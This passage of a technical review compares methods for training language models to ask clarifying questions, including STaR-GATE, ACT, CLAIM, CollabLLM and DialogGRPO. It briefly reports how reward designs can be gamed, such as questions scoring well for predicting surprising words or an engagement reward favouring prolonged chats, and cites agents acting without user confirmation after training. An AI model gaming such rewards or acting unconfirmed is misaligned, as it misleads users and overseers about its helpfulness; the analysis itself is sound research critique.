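The oracle is told to leave out irrelevant parts of the character's background, but Zara's ideal answer still compares unexpected interview questions to her "enigmatic letters" and recommends a calming routine because sailing calms her. A question about hobbies can therefore earn a high score, because replies score well when they predict otherwise surprising words, whether or not those words help. Suppose that hearing about sailing raises the probability of the word "sailing" in the ideal answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. This adds $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ to the score. Hearing that the interview is online might raise the probability of "virtual" from 1 in 20 to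 1 in 2, which adds only 2.3, although the interview format matters more for her preparation.

GPT-4's verdicts don't correct for this, since it was told to pick the answer "more aligned with the user's background and preferences". Still, a real applicant would notice that the trained model's published answer to Zara is better. It told her to practise explaining her work in simple terms, which her replies had shown she struggles to do. The original model gave her a ten-point list that included dressing professionally. But the trained model got its information by asking about her background, her industry, her strengths and weaknesses, and the appeal of the organisation, all in one message, and the score doesn't penalise the effort of replying.

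STaR-GATE also doesn't teach a model *whether* to ask. The questioner's instructions forbid it to answer during the questioning stage and threaten it with a $2,000 charge if it does. The dataset also includes the request "How do I get ahold of my Congressman", for which the chatbot needs at most the user's address, but the instructions still call for an open-ended question about the user's preferences.

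The role-player is unusually cooperative because it has a short, vivid biography to draw on and instructions to help the assistant. The win rate after two rounds fell from 72% to 65% when Mistral 7B played the user, and it peaked at 62% with Gemma 7B. Andukuri and colleagues also tried conversations with replies from the wrong character. These replies also made the ideal answer more probable as training went on, though much less than replies from the right character did, so part of the measured gain didn't depend on learning about the particular user. They attribute this to overlap between characters, such as a shared interest in cooking.

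More realistic users are probably harder to question. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tested assistants with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like a user. UserLM-8b varied its wording more than GPT-4o did in the same role, and the assistants performed worse with it than with GPT-4o. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents to serve people who describe their needs less completely than ideal simulated users do, but reports that some agents acted without confirmation after training.

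Some evidence suggests that clarification training can also work with people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a human study in which a trained assistant came closer to the reference result than its untrained version did. The trained assistant also used about 1,420 fewer tokens per round, mostly because its internal reasoning was shorter. Andukuri and colleagues trained a different system, though, and didn't test it with people.

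### ACT: the right action and the right outcome

ACT, short for action-based contrastive self-training, teaches a model when to ask. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from existing conversations and label each of the assistant's messages "clarify" or "answer". They use the message from the dataset as the preferred reply and have Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write a rejected reply that takes the opposite action.

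In one example, a financial table lists investments in the Americas of $3,419 in lease receivables and $6,726 in loan receivables. A user asks, "What is the recorded investment for Americas?" The assistant in the dataset asks which kind of investment the user means, so this question is the preferred reply. The rejected reply would be a direct answer, such as "$3,419".

Training starts with these fixed pairs and updates them as it proceeds. The current model writes a reply to each request, and a classifier checks whether the reply asks a question or gives an answer. If that action differs from the one in the dataset, the model's reply becomes the new rejected reply. If it matches, a simulated user responds to any question, and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer. The whole conversation becomes the new preferred reply if the final answer is correct, and the new rejected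 reply if it is wrong. The model then trains on the updated pair with DPO.

This procedure lets the model learn from its own mistakes. A rejected reply written by Gemini may be one the small model would never have produced, so making it less likely would help little.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. They used three datasets: PACIFIC, which has questions about financial tables and text; Abg-CoQA; and AmbigSQL, a new set of database requests. To build AmbigSQL, they had a language model remove information from clear requests, so that "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers."

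| Measure (0–100) | Fine-tuning, 50 | ACT, 50 | Fine-tuning, 250 | ACT, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC: right action | 69.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| PACIFIC: final answer | 61.3 | 61.9 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| PACIFIC: final answer after a question | 43.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| Abg-CoQA: final answer | 64.2 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| AmbigSQL: final query correct | 21.9 | 43.6 | 51.0 | 52.3 |

(The column headings give the number of training conversations. "Right action" is an average of F1 scores for asking and answering, and the scores for final answers on PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA measure similarity to the dataset's answer.)

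ACT beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on every measure in the table, usually by more when data was scarce. With 50 PACIFIC conversations, ACT chose the right action more often, but its final answers were barely better overall. Most PACIFIC requests are clear, so handling the unclear ones better has little effect on the average. On AmbigSQL, ACT's advantage shrank from 21.7 points to 1.3 as the number of conversations grew. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 training examples reached 63.1, so ACT is mainly useful to developers who have few conversations.

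AmbigSQL also makes deciding whether to ask look easier than it is, probably because requests with words removed are easy to recognise as incomplete. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 conversations, the model chose the right action 97.2% of the time but produced a correct query only 43.3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to show what each contributes. When they trained on 50 PACIFIC conversations without simulating how each would continue, the score for choosing the right action fell only from 82.2 to 81.4, but the score for answers after a clarifying question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. The simulation mainly taught the model to use the user's reply, much as in STaR-GATE. When they also stopped sampling responses from the model and trained on the fixed pairs, the score for answers after a question was 40.5, below the 43.5 from ordinary fine-tuning.

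### How much ACT depends on its labels

The action labels are essential. When Chen and colleagues chose the preferred and rejected actions at random, the model's score for choosing the right action dropped to 63.2, below the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

The labels don't have to come from people. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 98.5% of the human labels on PACIFIC, and training on its labels gave nearly the same results. But Gemini only had to recognise whether an existing message was a question or an answer, not judge whether the person should have asked. ACT still takes the timing of every question from the original conversation.

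In an earlier version of *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this assumption the biggest limitation of their work. The assumption is safer for PACIFIC, whose annotators agreed fairly well on when to clarify (0.62), than for Abg-CoQA, where agreement was lower (0.26). On Abg-CoQA with 250 conversations, ACT was no better than fine-tuning at choosing the labelled action (53.3 against 53.5), though its final answers were better.

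ACT's rule for updating pairs can also penalize good responses when the dataset's labels are wrong. If the dataset's assistant answered directly, ACT rejects any question the model asks, even one that would have led to a better answer. Double-turn scoring would instead have compared the outcomes. ACT also rejects a correct direct answer if the dataset's assistant asked a question.

Judging by the final answer can also reward a useless question. In an Abg-CoQA story, Meghan whispers to her sister Lizzie, "are you awake?" When a user asks what Meghan asked, the ACT model asks whether the user means that morning or the night before. The simulated user picks the night before. The model ignores this reply and answers that Meghan asked whether Lizzie was awake *that morning*, which Chen and colleagues count as correct.

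### CLAIM: asking until the models agree

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) make their training data without invented characters, ideal answers or human conversations. They give a request to five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They use the embeddings to group the answers by meaning, then compute the entropy $E$ of the groups with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

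If all five answers agree, $E = 0$. If one differs from the other four, $E \approx 0.50$, the lowest nonzero value possible with five answers. A value of 0.45 or more counts as a sign that the request needs clarification, so any disagreement meets the threshold.

Models can disagree about a clear request because it is factually difficult, or agree about an unclear one because they all make the same assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have a reasoning model judge separately whether the request lacks essential information. If its verdict conflicts with the entropy test, another model chooses the label. Such conflicts arose for 52.4% of the training examples, so this last model determined more than half of the labels. Two coin flips would conflict about as often, so the two tests give little support to each other.

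If the request needs clarification, DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions about different missing details and a simulated reply to each. The five models answer the request again with each question and reply included, and the question that reduces entropy the most becomes the training example. Suppose the five answers to "Recommend some coffee shops" split into groups of two, two and one, which gives an entropy of $E \approx 1.05$. Entropy falls by 1.05 if all five answers agree once the city is included, but doesn't fall if they stay split the same way after a preference for dark roast is included.

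CLAIM tests each question with only one reply, written by the same model that wrote the question, whereas expected information gain averages over the replies a user might give.

The process takes up to 25 model calls per request and about 5.7 million tokens per 1,000 examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples and then trained it further with GRPO. The GRPO reward is based on agreement with the decisions in the synthetic data, plausibility and correct formatting. The finished model needs only one call per request.

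They tested it on synthetic requests (ClariLM-test), vague task instructions (IN3) and a general benchmark (CLAMBER), and compared it with ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples. In the table, "decision" is the percentage of correct choices about whether to ask, and "detail" is the percentage of questions that a language model judged to be about the same missing detail as the reference question.

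| Model | Decision: ClariLM-test | Decision: IN3 | Decision: CLAMBER | Detail: ClariLM-test | Detail: IN3 | Detail: CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 61.4 | 78.7 | 54.9 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| ClariLM | 81.3 | 89.7 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no information gain | 77.7 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned, full method | 79.6 | 85.2 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
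| CLAIM (fine-tuned, then GRPO) | 81.9 | 87.0 | 65.2 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the training examples. Choosing questions by information gain raised the share of questions that targeted the right detail by 12 to 21 points. GRPO produced small gains on two datasets but a drop from 71.6% to 63.2% on IN3.

CLAIM is less impressive at deciding whether to ask. About 88% of the IN3 requests need clarification, so a model that always asked would score slightly higher than CLAIM. On CLAMBER, where half the requests need clarification, CLAIM scores 65.2%, only 15 points above chance.

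None of these measures shows whether a question led to a better answer. Yang and colleagues also had experts and ordinary users compare CLAIM's outputs with those of other models. The raters preferred CLAIM to most of the other models more often than not, though there were more ties with the larger models. But they judged each question before anyone had replied to it, which is the same single-turn judgement that Zhang and colleagues wanted to replace.

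### When models agree on a wrong answer

CLAIM treats agreement between models as a sign that a request is clear, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but one pair of related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Choosing models from different developers, as Yang and colleagues did, should help, but choosing strong ones may reduce the benefit.

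Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

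Those studies measured shared errors of fact or prediction, whereas CLAIM's main risk is a shared interpretation. If all five models assume that "football" means soccer, the entropy is zero and the request looks clear. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest this happens. Disagreement among the five models flagged 73.2% of IN3 requests, so it missed at least 15% of all requests there that needed clarification. On CLAMBER it flagged too many requests, 61.1% when only half needed a question.

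Shared errors can also distort the choice of question. If a reply leads all five models to name the same wrong player, the entropy falls to zero and the question gets the highest possible score. The oracle's answer in STaR-GATE and the dataset's answer in ACT at least provide a target other than agreement among the models. The reasoning model and the arbiter in CLAIM can correct some mistakes about whether to ask, but neither checks whether the answers that follow a question are true.

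### One request, different questions

If Zara asks for help with a job interview, each system could prefer a different question. Suppose the candidates are "What kind of job is it?", "What do you enjoy in your free time?" and "Is the interview in person or by video?"

STaR-GATE could favour the question about free time because Zara's reply would mention sailing, which appears in her ideal answer and is hard to predict otherwise. The variant trained on the oracle's answers did ask Zara about her free time and work experience.

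ACT's choice depends on what a person did in the training conversation. Suppose a careers adviser asked whether the interview was by video, learned that it was, and gave advice about cameras and lighting. ACT would probably prefer the question about video, because it leads to a similar answer. Asking about the job is also the right action, but that question could be rejected if it led to advice about research talks. If the adviser had given general tips immediately, ACT would reject all three questions without simulating a reply.

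CLAIM would score each question by how much the reply reduces the entropy of the five models' answers. Suppose four models give the same general checklist and one gives advice for software engineers, so the entropy is 0.50. If DeepSeek-V3 writes the reply "a nursing post" and all five models then give similar advice for nurses, the entropy falls to 0 and the question about the job scores 0.50. A reply about sailing changes none of the answers, so the question about sailing scores 0. If a reply about video leads three models to discuss cameras while two keep the checklist, the entropy rises to 0.67. The question about video then scores −0.17, even if the advice about cameras is useful.

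The kind of job is probably the most useful thing to ask most applicants about, because it affects nearly all of the advice. CLAIM selects that question here, but it detects a need to ask only because one of the five models gave a different answer. If all five had given the same checklist, the decision to ask would have depended on the reasoning model and the arbiter.

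## Rewarding a reply for its effect on the whole conversation: CollabLLM

STaR-GATE, ACT and CLAIM score questions by what the user's answer makes possible. But someone who wants help with a speech or a program often needs several exchanges, and the most useful next message may be a draft or a suggestion instead of a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward that applies to any kind of message and depends on how the conversation goes afterwards.

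### Looking ahead

The calculation starts from one candidate reply. A simulated user responds to it, the chat model replies, and they continue for a set number of exchanges (an exchange is a user message and the model's reply to it). The system does this several times from the same point, scores each conversation and gives the average back to the candidate. Wu and colleagues call this average the *multiturn-aware reward*:

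$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(h, m, f_i \mid g).$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the candidate reply, $g$ is the user's goal, which the chat model can't see, and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the simulated continuations. In training, $n$ was 3 and each continuation lasted up to two exchanges. The score of one conversation is

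$$R = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + I.$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. $N$ is the number of tokens that the user has to read and write. $\lambda$ is the penalty per token, and the total penalty is capped at 1. $I$ is another language model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user types "Write a speech for my sister's wedding". The model could write a generic speech immediately, or it could ask whether the speech should be funny or serious. For each reply, the table gives invented average scores for success, length penalty and engagement, in that order, with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

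| Later exchanges simulated | Draft first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 − 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.65 | 0 − 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.11 + 0.3 = 0.69 | 0 − 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.6 − 0.17 + 0.3 = 0.73 | 0.7 − 0.08 + 0.6 = 1.22 |

With no simulation, the draft scores higher than the question because the question hasn't produced a speech. The draft still scores higher after one exchange, in which the user says "funny" and the model asks for a story about the sister. In the second exchange, the user tells the story and the model writes the speech. The success score of 0.7 is the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The 0.4 comes from a simulated user who couldn't think of a story. Over the same two exchanges, the user who received a draft has to read and correct two more versions of it.

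Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a coding example. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply is a program that also removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't request, and the other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated only the helpfulness of each reply gave the program a higher score. Scoring by task success alone gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When length and engagement were added, the question scored slightly higher than the program. Simulating later exchanges made its lead much larger, especially with two or three of them.

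### Documents, code and mathematics

For training data, GPT-4o played the assistant and GPT-4o-mini played the user in 500 conversations for each of three tasks. At each point the system ranked several replies by their multiturn-aware reward. The best replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and better and worse replies formed preference pairs for DPO. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this recorded data, then trained it further online, simulating during training what followed the model's own replies.

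The document task uses 100 articles from the website Medium. The simulated user sees an article and tries to get the assistant to produce something like it. The result is scored with BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences. The coding task has 600 problems and is scored by how often the final program passes its tests. The mathematics task has 200 problems from the hardest level of a standard dataset. The simulated users start with vague or incomplete requests and occasionally make mistakes, which probably helps explain the low scores.

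There were two baselines, the original Llama model and the same model with detailed instructions to ask clarifying questions and be proactive.

| Model | Documents: BLEU | Code: pass rate (%) | Maths: correct (%) | Documents: tokens | Code: tokens | Maths: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 2,490 | 1,590 | 3,400 |
| Instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2,180 | 1,510 | 2,900 |
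| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 2,210 | 1,350 | 2,880 |
| DPO, recorded data | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 2,150 | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 2,000 | 1,310 | 2,370 |
| Fine-tuning, then online PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 2,000 | 1,350 | 2,590 |

(Tokens are those the model wrote per conversation.)

Wu and colleagues report that the online DPO version improved task performance over the instructed model by a relative average of 18.5%. The absolute gains are 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is 33 correct answers instead of 25, which on its own could easily be chance. It is more convincing that every trained version beat both baselines on all three tasks. The trained models also wrote less in nearly every case.

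Simulating more of the conversation generally improved results. On the document task, Wu and colleagues compared rewards based on simulations of the next one, two or three exchanges with rewards based only on the immediate reply. All three simulation-based rewards did better on BLEU, length and engagement. The researchers chose two exchanges for training as a compromise between performance and the computation needed for simulation.

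The model also asked questions more often on Abg-CoQA, a task it hadn't trained on. After online DPO on the coding conversations, it asked a question for 52.8% of ambiguous requests, up from 16.3% for the original model, and for 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between these rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model got better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones, but its unnecessary questions would still annoy a user whose requests were mostly clear.

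### What 201 writers thought

Wu and colleagues also tested the system with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person received a random document type (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement) and chose a topic from a list. They wrote short answers to at least six planning questions to form a rough idea of what they wanted. Then they worked on a text of about 200 to 500 words with an anonymous assistant, chosen at random from the original Llama model, the instructed one and CollabLLM.

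The participants had to complete at least eight exchanges. They rated the interaction after every three exchanges, then rated both the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10 at the end. They earned $10 per conversation, which took 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks.

| Measure | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document "very good" (9–10) | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Rated the document at least "good" (8 or more) | 88.5% | 91.4% |
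| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

According to Microsoft's *CollabLLM* blog post, documents written with CollabLLM had an average rating of 8.50, only 0.12 points above the better baseline. The interaction rating was only 0.14 points above. People who used CollabLLM took 129 seconds (10.4%) less time than people who used the original model, and 15.6% less time than people who used the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

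The paper's main claim is a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be the percentage-point difference between the shares of CollabLLM and original-model users who rated their document "very good". The percentages fit 33 of 58 people for CollabLLM and 24 of 61 for the original model, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. The ratings over time also favour CollabLLM. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, they fell for the original model but rose for CollabLLM and the instructed model, and CollabLLM stayed ahead of the instructed model throughout.

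Participants' comments suggest why. One praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Someone who used the original model complained that it agreed with almost everything, and someone who used the instructed model said it asked the same questions over and over. CollabLLM had this problem too, since one person had to repeat information.

The study was a fair comparison of three assistants on one task, but its rules favoured an assistant that asks questions. The instructions told participants to answer the assistant's questions thoughtfully and not to paste in all their planning notes at once. In everyday use, someone might paste their notes into the first message, making many of the questions unnecessary. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they couldn't accept an early draft or give up, and the study can't show whether people would tolerate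 the questions if they were free to leave. Finally, participants rated their own documents, and someone who has just answered several thoughtful questions may rate the result more highly than another reader would.

The simulated user is another reason for caution. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with 283 people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. An assistant trained against a role-playing language model, the kind of simulator CollabLLM uses, did no better than the untrained assistant, while one trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of comparisons.

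### Learning from recorded conversations

Live simulation takes a lot of computation. With three continuations of two exchanges each, scoring one candidate reply can take six simulated user messages and six further replies, plus the ratings. *DRIFT*, which proposes a method for training over several turns with less computation, notes that online training has to generate new conversations at every update, whereas fine-tuning on recorded conversations is efficient but works less well when they no longer resemble what the updated model would write.

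In CollabLLM's results, live simulation improved engagement more than task success. Online DPO beat offline DPO, which used recorded data, by only 0.4 to 1 point on the three measures of task success, but by 5 to 10 points on engagement. The online version also had an advantage in this comparison, because it started from the offline model and trained for longer.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, avoid live simulation during training. They record conversations once, score each one, and fine-tune on all of them in proportion to their scores. The training maximises

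$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, \tau) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, \tau_{t-1}) \right],$$

where $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is a recorded conversation with reward $r$, $a_t$ is the model's $t$-th message, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is the conversation before that message. The average is over the recorded conversations. If every reward were 1, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Mukherjee and colleagues ultimately want to maximise the new model's expected reward, which is the average reward of the conversations it would have. Let $u$ be the probability of a conversation under the new model divided by its probability under the model used in the recorded conversations. The expected reward is then the average of $u \cdot r$ over the recorded conversations. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ and the rewards aren't negative, this average is at least $J(\theta)$ plus a constant. Raising $J$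 therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. But the bound is exact only when the two models are identical, and it can fall far below the true value as the new model moves away from the recorded data.

This method is called Refit. A variant, Swift, replaces each reward with a GRPO-style advantage, calculated over the conversations about the same task. Suppose three conversations about a task earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. STaR-GATE would train on the first and discard the others. Refit would weight them by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so it would still imitate the worst conversation a little. Swift's weights would be 1, 0 and −1, so it would make the messages in the worst conversation less likely. However, the lower-bound guarantee no longer holds with negative weights. Both methods give every message in a conversation the same weight, so a useless question gets as much credit as a useful one in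 the same conversation. Methods that credit each question separately try to solve this problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which it sends three messages, using a rating by GPT-4o as the reward. Their method Swift had the highest accuracy in seven of 12 experiments on six datasets. However, these experiments involved no clarifying questions. A script posed a problem, told the model to think harder and then asked for its final answer.

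Two further experiments did encourage the model to ask questions, and a language model helped play the teacher who answered them. On OpenBookQA, a set of science exam questions, accuracy was 28% for Refit and 24% for Swift, compared with 10% for the original model and 20% for the best alternative, a method modelled on ACT. On SciQA, another science dataset, accuracy was 24% for Refit and 26% for Swift, compared with 6% for the original model and 14% for a version of STaR-GATE. The standard errors for the two new methods were about 6 points.

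These gains are weak evidence of better clarification. The model had to choose between four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. In the experiments without clarifying questions, the same training methods reached 65% to 68% on OpenBookQA and about 92% on SciQA. An exam question already contains everything needed to answer it, so it's a poor test of asking for missing information. GPT-4o also gave the original model a higher overall rating than either trained model in both experiments, even though training used this rating as the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test their models with people or compare them with CollabLLM. Weighting recorded conversations clearly takes less computation than live simulation, but these experiments don't show that it teaches a model to ask good questions.

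### Engagement and length

A reward for engagement could teach a model to keep the user talking. Suppose the question about the wedding speech had led to a success score of 0.4 after two exchanges, instead of 0.7, while drafting the speech immediately still led to 0.6. The question would score $0.4 - 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.92$, still more than the draft's 0.73, even though asking it led to a worse speech. The length penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the conversation that began with a question was shorter.

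The figures for the document task suggest that engagement can dominate the reward. Between the original model and the online DPO version, BLEU rose by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's use of fewer tokens was worth another 0.049. The engagement rating rose from 0.46 to 0.92. If training used the same scales, engagement accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement in reward. In the tests, the highest engagement rating is also reserved for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model can raise its rating by asking more.

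The length penalty discourages padding until it reaches its maximum. For documents, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so a thousand extra tokens lower the reward by 0.1 and must improve success or engagement by at least that much to make up for it. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the reduction is 0.5. The penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for the other two tasks. The average mathematics conversation was longer than 2,000 tokens for every model, so extra length late in a conversation of that length did not increase the penalty.

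Task success provides another safeguard, because a conversation full of questions scores nothing on $S$ until it produces an answer. Wu and Galley (2025) say in *Building the Future of Collaborative AI*, a post on the project's website, that asking repeatedly without making progress is usually inefficient. CollabLLM's conversations became shorter in all three simulated tasks, and people finished their documents sooner. These results don't fit the worst version of the objection, that the model would simply prolong conversations. It is unclear how much the engagement rating helped, since Wu and colleagues didn't compare CollabLLM with a version that looked ahead but used only success and length.

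*CollabBench* (2026), which trains agents to work with partners, instead combines a reward for communicating with judgements of quality, to discourage "excessive but uninformative communication". Mukherjee and colleagues suggest multiplying the reward by a factor below 1 for each step. With a factor of 0.9, a perfect answer would be worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. They didn't test this, because all their conversations had the same length.

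A penalty per step discourages interruptions, and a penalty per token discourages long messages. Neither measures how hard a question is to answer. "What was your revenue last year?" is a short question, but the user may have to search through their accounts to answer it.

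## Credit for each question: DialogGRPO and its graph of dialogue states

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DialogGRPO, a training method that, unlike Refit and Swift, gives each question its own credit. It avoids CollabLLM's live simulation by working out beforehand what each question would reveal and where it would lead. This requires knowing exactly what the user left out, so the researchers first built a dataset, VagueBench, by removing information from complete requests.

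### Hiding information in real requests

VagueBench starts from more than 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant, from users who had opted into research use. Filters discarded unsafe requests, greetings, requests that depended on earlier messages, and requests with too little detail to remove. This left 4,930 requests, about 5% of the total. Almost half are for advice or analysis, and another 31% are for information.

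Language models then listed each request's *intents*, the things the user wants done, and its *details*, the constraints on how to do them. The average request has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. In a check of 50 requests, these lists agreed with those of two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappas of 0.83 and 0.81, against 0.87).

Each request also has two vague versions. The *intent-vague* version makes it unclear what the user wants done but keeps the details. The *fully vague* version also removes most of the details.

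| Version | Example | Average share of information left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications | 100% |
| Intent-vague | Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications | 77.0% |
| Fully vague | Help me work on this article | 18.7% |

Zhang and colleagues asked the two annotators whether 100 of the vague requests warranted a clarifying question. They said yes for at least 96% of the intent-vague requests and all of the fully vague ones. But the annotators could see the complete version of each request, which makes anything missing look important. Someone who saw only the intent-vague example would probably guess, correctly, that the user wanted a summary.

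### The three measures

The test set contains 250 requests in all three versions. The language model GLM-5.1 simulates the user and is given the complete request and a list of the hidden facts. In one example, the chatbot sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food", but the user wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business meal, at about $120 per person and preferably with a private room. If the chatbot asks about the budget, the user reveals only the budget. If a question covers two hidden facts, the user reveals both, and if it covers none, the user gives a reply such as "you decide for me". The conversation can last up to ten turns.

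The *ask rate* is the share of requests to which the model first responds with a question. It should be high for vague requests and low for complete ones. A reply that gives an answer and then adds an optional question counts as an answer.

The second measure is the average number of hidden facts the model recovers per turn in which it asks a question. It covers only conversations in which the model asks at least one question.

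*Answer coverage* is an F1 score that compares the final answer with the full list of intents and details. Leaving out the user's facts lowers recall, and assuming things the user never wanted lowers precision. If the list has six facts, and the answer covers three of them and adds one unwanted assumption, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and coverage is 0.6. Coverage doesn't measure whether the answer is good, so an invented restaurant near University Avenue with private rooms and the right prices would get full marks.

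### A graph of what the model has learned

For each training request, DialogGRPO builds a graph of the ways a conversation could go. Each node is the set of facts learned so far, and the first node contains those in the opening request. Each edge is a question that leads to the node that adds the facts in the user's reply. Every edge adds at least one fact, so no path can return to an earlier node, which makes this a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

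At each node, GLM-5.1 is given the conversation and the facts that are still hidden, and it proposes several questions. The simulated user replies to each, and another step extracts the facts from the reply. Questions that reveal nothing stay in the data as poor examples, but the graph doesn't continue from them. A path ends when no facts are still hidden, when a language model judges that the conversation contains enough for a satisfactory answer, or when the path reaches a maximum length.

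Asking about the area and then the budget yields the same facts as asking in the reverse order, so DialogGRPO merges the two paths into one node. If five hidden facts come out one at a time, merging reduces the graph from 326 nodes, one for each ordered sequence of revealed facts, to 32, one for each possible set. The system can then reuse the scores beyond a shared node for every path that reaches it.

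A merged node keeps only the shortest conversation that leads to it. A user who has answered four questions therefore looks the same as one who gave the same facts in a single reply, although the first may have less patience for another question.

### Scoring a question

The reward for a question $e$ has two parts:

$$R(e) = \alpha \min(n_e, n_{\max}) + Q(e).$$

The first part is the immediate gain, where $n_e$ is the number of new facts in the reply, $\alpha$ is the value of each fact, and the cap $n_{\max}$ stops one very productive question from dominating. The second part, $Q(e)$, is the lookahead value. The system samples several paths from the next node to the end of the graph, scores each one as its final answer coverage minus a penalty $\lambda$ for every question on the path, and averages the scores. If the next node is the end of a path, $Q(e)$ is the coverage there.

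A question that reveals nothing has no next node, so its reward is the average lookahead value at the current node minus a penalty $\lambda$ for the wasted turn. This can be higher than the reward for a productive question that leads to a node with a value well below average.

Suppose the user has confirmed that they want a restaurant recommendation, and that $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.15$. The table shows the scores for three possible questions, calculated with invented lookahead values.

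| Question | New facts | Immediate gain | Lookahead value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which area, and what's the occasion? | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.22 |
| What's your budget? | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Does anyone have an allergy? | 0 | 0 | 0.65 − 0.15 | 0.5 | −1.22 |

The first question leaves two facts to find. Two more questions could recover both and give full coverage, so the lookahead value is $1 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.7$. The allergy question gets the lowest reward because the original request didn't mention allergies, although a careful restaurant might well ask about them.

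The last column shows each question's group-relative advantage from GRPO, calculated over the questions at this node. Their average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.163, so the first question's advantage is $(0.9 - 0.7) / 0.163 \approx 1.22$.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to reduce the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs. PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the chat model, to predict how well a reply will turn out. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of a group of replies (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments). This works well for a maths problem, where every reply in the group starts from the same text. But conversations soon diverge, so the third question in one may follow very different replies from the third question in another. In DialogGRPO's graph, all the questions in a group start from the same facts.

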